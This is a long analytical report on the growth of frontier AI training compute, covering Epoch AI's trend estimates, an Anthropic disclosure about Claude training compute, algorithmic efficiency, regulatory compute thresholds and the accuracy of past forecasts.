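| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

Over five years, growth of 3.3× per year multiplies compute by about 390, and growth of 9.5× per year multiplies it by about 77,000. The 9.5× rate also reflects catching up, because language models started small and reached the size of the largest models of other kinds around 2020. Their growth then slowed to about 5× per year.

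Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers the frontier trend from 4.2× to 3.3×. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute was used to simulate games that generated training data. That choice was reasonable in 2024, but it's harder to defend now that language model developers also use a lot of compute to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI also tested its rates on known models. Growth of 4× per year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP predicts 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and growth of 5× predicts 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10^25. But this is a weak test, because the data used to estimate those rates included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, a forecaster would have found growth of 3.2× for notable models and 6.9× for the frontier. Those rates predict between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP,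 a ninefold range that contains the estimate for GPT-4.

Epoch AI's current headline estimate is that training compute for language models that were among the top five by compute has grown 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has broken down the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× per year, the length of runs 1.53× and the peak speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. These shares are for the top ten models. Among the top five, the share from more chips is closer to half.

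Multiplying the growth rates of the three factors gives 3.6× per year, but training compute grew 4.2× per year. The shortfall comes mainly from missing data. A developer may reveal how many chips it used but not for how long, so the model counts towards the trend in chip count but not the trend in training duration. When Epoch AI used only models for which it had all three numbers, their product grew 4.3× per year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2×.

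Rising utilisation may also have contributed. It grew about 1.1× per year among the 22 models with an estimate, and including it would raise the product of the separate trends to 4.0×. Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the sample was small and the interval included zero growth.

These factors describe the trend since 2018, so their product need not equal 5×. Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.4× per year for the top five language models since 2020. More chips, faster chips and better utilisation must therefore account for the remaining factor of 3.6 per year.

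### Why longer runs stop paying

Suppose a training run must end on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits the developer to older algorithms and chips. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35× per year. Together these make a dollar of chip time worth about 4× as much after a year, so starting a month earlier makes each day of the run worth about 11% less.

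For a three-month run, an extra month adds 33% more time, which easily makes up for the loss. For a twelve-month run, it adds only 8%, and the developer would do better to wait. The two effects balance when

best run length = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

A run twice as long, ending on the same day, would achieve 26% less. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6 to 14 months. If run length keeps growing 1.4× per year, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

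The limit depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold per year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run falls to 5.7 months. If the same trend held, frontier runs passed that length in early 2026.

The limit is also less strict than the formula suggests. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. They can also resume training an existing model with better methods instead of starting again, which makes it unclear what counts as one run. But longer runs can't keep supplying a third of the growth for long. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5× to 3.6× per year unless developers added chips faster.

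### Models whose makers publish nothing

When a developer reveals neither its chips nor its model's size, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and Epoch AI also uses whatever it knows about the developer's chips.

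This method assumes that the model being estimated turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the models on the curve. When Epoch AI estimated compute for leading language models from 2024, it compared them only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Even so, if a developer needs only a third as much compute as its rivals to reach the same score, the estimate for its model will be three times too high.

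Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three levels of confidence, each with a 90% interval:

- Confident estimates are within a factor of 3. Most of these rest on published details or on a narrow assumption, such as utilisation between 30% and 50%.
- Likely estimates are within a factor of 10. For a medical model called MedBERT, the developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which alone could change the answer fourfold.
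- Speculative estimates are within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in this group because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

Taken literally, the last interval means that GPT-4 used between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A trend can still be much more accurate than the points on it because independent errors partly cancel, though shared errors do not. If estimates were right in 2020 but had drifted to three times too high by 2026, true growth would be 4.2× per year instead of the estimated 5×.

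### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pre-training loss in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use loss to limit their own pace. According to IT之家's Chinese news report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan also remarked that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less.

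Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the scaling-law paper, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He also said that some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier, IT之家 wrote in a second report. He clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion.

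The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic has kept internal, and the newest scores well above any Claude model the company sells.

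Nesov's revision of his own estimates shows how an outsider can go wrong. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly from the price of running them. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each:

6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure he lowered these to 450 billion and 60, which gives

6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 = 7.3 × 10^25

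His estimate of the hardware's total speed fell by the same factor of four. He now thinks Anthropic used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the speed of each chip. Both versions are internally consistent, so checking the operation count against the hardware would not have exposed the mistake.

The disclosure is hard to reconcile with 5× annual growth in the training compute of the best models. At that rate, compute would grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to about 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2026, a hundred times the 10^26 FLOP that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. A run that size would cost around $14 billion at the earlier H100 example's 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Newer chips would reduce that, but not to anywhere near the roughly $400 million cost of the most expensive known run.

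In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute grew 4.3× per year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If no run had exceeded Grok 4 by July 2026, the rate since GPT-3 would drop to 3.4× per year. It's more likely that a developer has exceeded it and kept the run secret, but then there is very little data for the recent part of the trend.

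Epoch AI has not yet had time to respond. It last updated its trends dashboard on 5 November and, according to its *AI scaling*, its model database on 24 November. Even a full correction might not change the 5× figure, because Epoch AI defines the frontier by compute, and a Claude model that turns out to have used less compute may drop out of the top five. The trend would then remain accurate for the largest runs but be less informative about the most capable models.

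### Algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan explains the low figures by saying that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capability gains than larger training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

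Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. To measure it over several years, researchers need to compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold per year. At that pace, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

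If raw compute grows 5× per year, raw compute and efficiency together grow 30× per year, with raw compute supplying slightly less than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The two estimates are not independent, because researchers infer efficiency from capability and estimated compute. If they have overestimated the compute of recent models, efficiency has improved faster than they think.

Earlier estimates were lower. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 per year. Byrnes (2026) doubts even that rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that, apart from the move to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% per year. Byrnes, who says he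 is no expert on training language models, gives three reasons why other figures are higher.

A gain in utilisation can be counted twice, once as efficiency and once as growth in compute. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to connect, and its engineers bring it back up to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. An outsider who sees unchanged utilisation on a larger cluster has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

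Another is better training data, including text written by experts or by stronger models, which accounts for much of the improvement. Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from software tuning. Excluding hardware, his guesses imply a 100-fold saving over seven years, or 1.9× per year.

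The last reason is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If developers adopted the method once and then only made their runs bigger, measured efficiency would keep rising without any new invention. Byrnes, citing work by Gundlach and colleagues, thinks this accounts for most of Epoch AI's older estimate. Davidson expects the effect on companies' own figures to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of their runs changes little in that time.

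Much of this dispute is about what to call the gains. To predict how capable next year's 10^26 FLOP model will be, a forecaster should include gains from better data, whatever their label, and consider efficiency at that scale rather than at nanochat's. The higher estimates are more useful for that purpose, and Kaplan's account supports them. But if part of the gain depends on growing scale, it will shrink when training runs stop growing, so a forecaster can't assume both sixfold progress and constant compute.

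### Reinforcement learning

Raw compute also counts an operation in pre-training the same as one in reinforcement learning, although the two can add very different amounts of capability. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
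|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of that difference must come from what happened after pre-training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, probably because OpenAI used far more compute to pre-train it, yet it scores lower than both o1 and o3. Ranking these models by pre-training compute would therefore not match their ranking by score.

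Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on the company's own scale, while their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.5.

Adding the operations used in reinforcement learning would make the totals more complete, but outsiders rarely know how many were used, and Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column. Even a complete total wouldn't show how the developer divided the compute among the stages of training, which seems to matter a great deal.

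### Thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

Until recently, the main worry was that these thresholds would cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6× per year.

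According to Anthropic's disclosure, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the 10^26 threshold, and McCandlish said that using this threshold alone could miss them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this change could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

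How long a lower threshold would last depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The same reduction would take about two years at threefold per year, and almost nine years at the 30% per year that Byrnes allows for core algorithms alone.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely, and combining it with other measures over time. Such a filter still works if it catches a few harmless models, but not if dangerous models fall below the threshold. Regulators also can't rely on outside estimates to enforce a threshold. The error band of a typical "likely" estimate extends a factor of ten from the estimate, which is as large as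 the gap between the two thresholds, so only the developer's records can show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

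## Projecting compute with each measure

Extending four of the trends for five years from the end of 2026 gives results that differ by a factor of more than 500.

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth by the end of 2031 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, doubling every two years | 1.41× | 5.7× | How many transistors will a chip hold? |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 7.3× | How much more throughput will the same hardware budget buy? |
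| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 98× | How much new capacity will all buyers get? |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 3,100× | How large will the largest training runs be? |

Only the last row is about training compute. If its trend holds, a forecast of training compute based on Moore's Law will be too low by a factor of about 550.

Training compute and chip sales can't grow at such different rates forever. For the largest run to grow 32 times as much as chip sales, it has to use a larger share of the world's chips, last longer, or both.

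The rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for performance per dollar, 36% to 66% per year, implies growth of 4.7× to 12.6× over five years. Its interval for training compute, 4× to 6× per year, implies growth of 1,000× to 7,800× over the same period.

### Do the rates fit together?

Multiplying the growth rate of training cost by that of performance per dollar should give the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI currently estimates that training cost grows 3.5× per year and performance per dollar 1.49× per year. Their product is 5.2×, close to the direct estimate of 5× for training compute.

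This is a weak check because the periods differ. The 5× rate starts in 2020, the 1.49× rate covers 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI gives no period for the 3.5×. The match is worse for rates whose periods overlap more. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4× per year from 2016 to 2023, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew 1.41× per year from 2007 to 2025. Multiplying these rates gives 3.4× per year, but the training compute of the top ten models grew 4.2× per year from 2018 to May 2024. Rising utilisation may explain part of the gap.

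The estimates also share data. A cost estimate multiplies a run's chip-hours by a price, and many compute estimates multiply the same chip-hours by a throughput. If the chip-hours are wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor and still agree.

### Splitting the forecast by money or by chips

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out her formula:

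effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so it counts how many FLOP the same result would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra assumed that each part would grow exponentially and then level off:

- FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 1.32× per year, and levels off by 2100 after a million-fold gain.
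- Spending on one run rises to at most 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra compared this with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which she put at around 0.5% of US GDP for four years.
- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

She also sketched how hardware might improve 144-fold in about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper chips, because when designs change less often, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more chips and buyers can use each chip for longer.

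Her hardware rate is consistent with recent estimates for AI chips, which range from 1.30× to 1.49× per year. Her algorithmic rate is 1.26× to 1.41× per year, far below the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. The spending limit, one percent of US GDP, is now about $330 billion. The cost of a training run would reach that limit in late 2031 if it grew 3.5× per year from $400 million.

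Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), also converts dollars into compute but includes an extra cost for expanding production quickly, so doubling investment in one year adds less than twice the compute. Investment in the model also depends on how much AI adds to the economy.

The other approach starts from the physical supply of chips:

training compute = throughput per mm² of chip × mm² produced × share used in one run × time

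AI 2027 used this approach to forecast compute. It projected that throughput per mm² would grow 1.35× per year and the area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65× per year, so the world's capacity would grow about 2.25× per year. It also projected that the leading developer's share of that capacity would grow about 1.5× per year, so that developer's compute would grow 3.4× per year.

The 1.65× figure is based on two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. AI 2027 assumed that capacity for each would double every year, but that harder manufacturing would reduce this growth by a factor of 1.2. It did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023.

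One argument for counting chips is that FLOP per dollar depends on profit margins. Suppose an H100 sells for $24,000 at an 80% gross margin, and its share of the server and network brings the total to $42,000. If competition cut the margin to 60%, the chip would sell for $12,000 and the total would fall to $30,000. A dollar would then buy 1.4 times as much computing, which would look like a year of technical progress even though the chip and its throughput per mm² had not changed.

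The counterargument is that such a gain is limited and can happen only once. Even with no profit, the total would be $22,800, and a dollar would buy 1.8 times as much. That is less than two years of progress at 1.41× per year, so it matters in a three-year forecast but very little in a 20-year one.

The chip-based formula's own weak point is the share of the world's chips that goes to one training run. That share depends on how much a developer can pay compared with other buyers, so a forecaster still has to consider budgets. Profit margins on chips can also affect how many chips exist, because profits fund research and encourage manufacturers to expand.

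The chip-based formula is therefore less sensitive to profit margins when projecting the world's total computing power. When H100 rental prices rose in 2026, a dollar rented less computing power, but the number of chips in the world did not fall. Most of this advantage disappears when projecting a single developer's training runs.

A forecaster can also use each formula to check the other. Suppose that in the 2030s investment grows 1.1× per year and performance per dollar grows 1.4×, so compute grows 1.54×. If chip area grows 1.3× per year and throughput per mm² grows 1.2×, compute grows 1.56×. A large difference between the two results would suggest the forecaster had overlooked something, such as a change in margins.

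### When leading developers run out of room

Leading developers have been growing faster than the world's supply of computing power. They can keep doing so only until they use most of it. The time left is

years = ln(maximum share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other work.

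Estimating their share also requires the world total. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were working if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

The table assumes that the developers' compute grows 4× per year and that their combined share can't exceed 80%. The world's stock grows either 3× per year, as in 2025, or 2.5×, the recent rate for chip sales.

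| Developers | Working world total | Share, end of 2025 | Reach 80% if the world grows 3× | Reach 80% if the world grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 16 million | 18% | early 2031 | early 2029 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 12 million | 24% | early 2030 | mid-2028 |
| All five | 16 million | 38% | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |
| All five | 12 million | 51% | mid-2027 | end of 2026 |

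The dates for all five are probably too early, because not all of them are growing 4× per year. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use by mid-2026, which implies growth of roughly 3× per year. SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, which moves capacity within the group without increasing its share.

At the 80% limit, the growth of the developers' compute would fall from 4× per year to the growth rate of world supply, 2.5× or 3× per year. Supply growth could also slow. AI 2027 forecast that a wafer shortage after 2027 would limit growth in chip production to about 1.25× per year. With chips improving 1.35× per year, the supply of compute would then grow about 1.7× per year.

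Growth in training compute would probably slow in stages. Suppose compute grows 5× per year until mid-2027, when runs may stop getting longer, then 3.6× per year until the end of 2029, and then 2.5× per year as supply becomes the limit. Over the five years to the end of 2031, it would grow about 340×, roughly a ninth of the growth if the 5× trend continued throughout. If supply grew only 1.7× per year in 2030 and 2031, the total would be about 160×.

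The rate for the middle period is in doubt. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in computing power behind frontier runs at around 2.4× per year. If training compute grew at that rate from mid-2027, total growth over the five years would be about 115×.

The compute used in a single training run has more room to grow than a developer's total compute. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 16 million H100e could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and training Grok 4 took about a quarter of a percent of that. A developer that can't get more chips could still train a larger model by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

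### How earlier projections turned out

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, to show that it could not last. By the end of 2021, the trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with that much compute at Google's cloud prices would have cost more than $450 million. In May 2023 the cost would have passed the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would have passed US GDP.

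Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost of training would still have passed US GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated, generously, that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year. On that estimate, a single model would have needed every data-centre chip for three years by the end of 2025. A tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved that date by only a year.

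The trend broke, as predicted, and GPT-3 had already fallen below it in 2020. Had the trend continued, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP by July 2025, 900 times the estimate for Grok 4. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that training compute grew more slowly in the early 2020s than for most of the 2010s.

The difficulty of coordinating so many chips has not so far become the main obstacle to larger models, although they also worried that it might. The largest system they described had 4,480 GPUs, and Meta later trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 with only a small loss of utilisation.

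In 2018 another researcher, Carey, estimated that OpenAI's trend could last 3.5 to 10 more years before a run cost 1% of US GDP. The trend ended much sooner. A limit on spending gives the latest date a trend can end, but developers may slow down long before they reach that limit.

In 2022 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. It simulated 10,000 paths in which training compute at first doubled every six months and later slowed to roughly the pace of Moore's Law. Epoch AI guessed the date of the slowdown, giving 75% weight to a scenario in which fast growth lasted about eight more years.

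This projection was accurate for the start of 2025, when no known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. By July, Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the top of the interval. The same projection gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP for 2030. Training compute would reach that level in mid-2030 if it grew only 2.5× per year from Grok 4.

AI 2027's April 2025 forecast was accurate about the world's supply of chips but inaccurate about training runs. It projected a total of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. Its starting figure for the end of 2024 was too high, at 8.5 million compared with the roughly 6.7 million implied by Epoch AI's figures. This error was partly cancelled out by too low a growth projection for 2025, 2.1× when the stock tripled.

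AI 2027 was also close on OpenAI, its example of a leading developer. It predicted that OpenAI would use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025. OpenAI's compute grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100e that year, which averages about 0.9 million if it grew at a constant percentage rate. AI 2027's cost table gave $16 billion for 2025, which matches later press reports. For 2026 it gave $40 billion, compared with the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend.

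But it also expected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to finish in February 2026, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. The main reason for this high figure is probably its assumption that 40% of the developer's compute would go to training runs. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and using that share would have lowered the forecast to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest known run. A developer may have trained a larger model in secret, so the forecast could be less wrong than it looks.

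| Projection | Projected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended by Lohn and Musser | 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 900 times too high |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 by July | 6 times too low |
| AI 2027, world stock | 18 million H100e, end of 2025 | about 20 million | 10% too low |
| AI 2027, leading developer's average compute | 1 million H100e, 2025 | about 0.9 million | 10% too high |
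| AI 2027, largest training run | 4 × 10^27 FLOP, February 2026 | 5 × 10^26, largest known | 8 times too high |

The outcomes for training runs are themselves estimates, and could be wrong by a factor of several.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Fitting a straight line to past data treats each departure from the line as temporary, so a bad year is assumed not to affect where the trend will be five years later. But if a chip shortage delays everyone's new data centres by a year, training compute may never return to the old line. A random walk with drift allows for this. Each year's value is last year's value plus average growth plus a random shock, so each shock carries over into all later years.

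Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on past technologies. They worked with the logarithm of each technology's cost and derived a formula for the expected squared error of a forecast:

squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the growth rate from limited data, since an error in the rate adds up every year. With five past yearly changes, the typical error is 2.9 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead, and 5 times as large ten years ahead.

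The pair collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each technology, they started from every possible year, estimated the trend from only the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

The errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of one good year to follow another, which makes long forecasts less accurate. Some technologies in the data had abrupt changes in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

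They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The cost of a transistor fell about 39% per year, and a typical yearly shock changed it by a factor of about 1.3. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 57% per year, and a typical yearly shock changed it by a factor of 2.3. Training compute has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

Suppose a typical yearly shock changes training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a forecaster has six years of data. The formula gives a typical error of about a factor of 5 after five years, so actual growth could easily be 640× or 15,000× instead of the forecast 3,100×. The range from 1,000× to 7,800× is narrower because it covers only uncertainty about the past growth rate.

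These results support extrapolating performance per dollar more than they support extrapolating training compute. Farmer and Lafond studied unit costs, which can keep falling while budgets stay the same. Training compute has grown mostly because developers spent more, which they can't do indefinitely.

### Parts that vary together

Another problem with splitting a forecast into parts is that the errors in the parts may be related. Suppose a five-year forecast of spending is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and a forecast of performance per dollar by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in training compute is a factor of 3.7. If the two forecasts are always wrong in the same direction, the typical error is a factor of 6. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, it is a factor of 1.5.

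For AI, growth in spending and growth in computing per dollar could plausibly be positively or negatively correlated. Strong demand raises spending, which pays for better chips, so forecasts of both may be too low at once. But strong demand also makes chips more expensive, as it did in 2026, so higher spending may come with less computing per dollar. A forecaster who draws the two growth rates independently in a simulation ignores both effects.

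Agreement between methods can be misleading for the same reason. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, here meaning costs fall at a steady rate over time, with forecasts from Wright's law. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both therefore has little reason to be more confident.

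### How a slowdown would delay capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

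Their argument has three steps:

1. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. If that compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to it.
3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, the growth rate of time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of that total.

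If research compute grew 2× per year instead of 4×, it would double half as often. Time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory by looking at how time horizon rises with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, and the theory predicts a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they did not consider two families decisive evidence.

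They then used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and then slows down. Under this scenario, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching one month at 80% reliability takes seven years longer than under the simple trend. This delay is longer because more of the progress towards the harder milestone happens during the slow period.

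The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers changes little, and halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45%. The larger risk to the forecast is a possibility the model rules out: AI systems could do more of the research themselves and find better algorithms without a matching increase in compute.

Progress has since been much faster than the trend they started from. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. At that pace, time horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's plans comes later, so it would not delay this milestone, though it could delay later ones. The faster pace is also evidence against the proportional rule. For the rule to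 hold, the growth rate of research compute would have had to nearly double on a logarithmic scale, from 4× per year to about 15×, but Anthropic's spending on research compute grew only 4.9× in the year to mid-2026.
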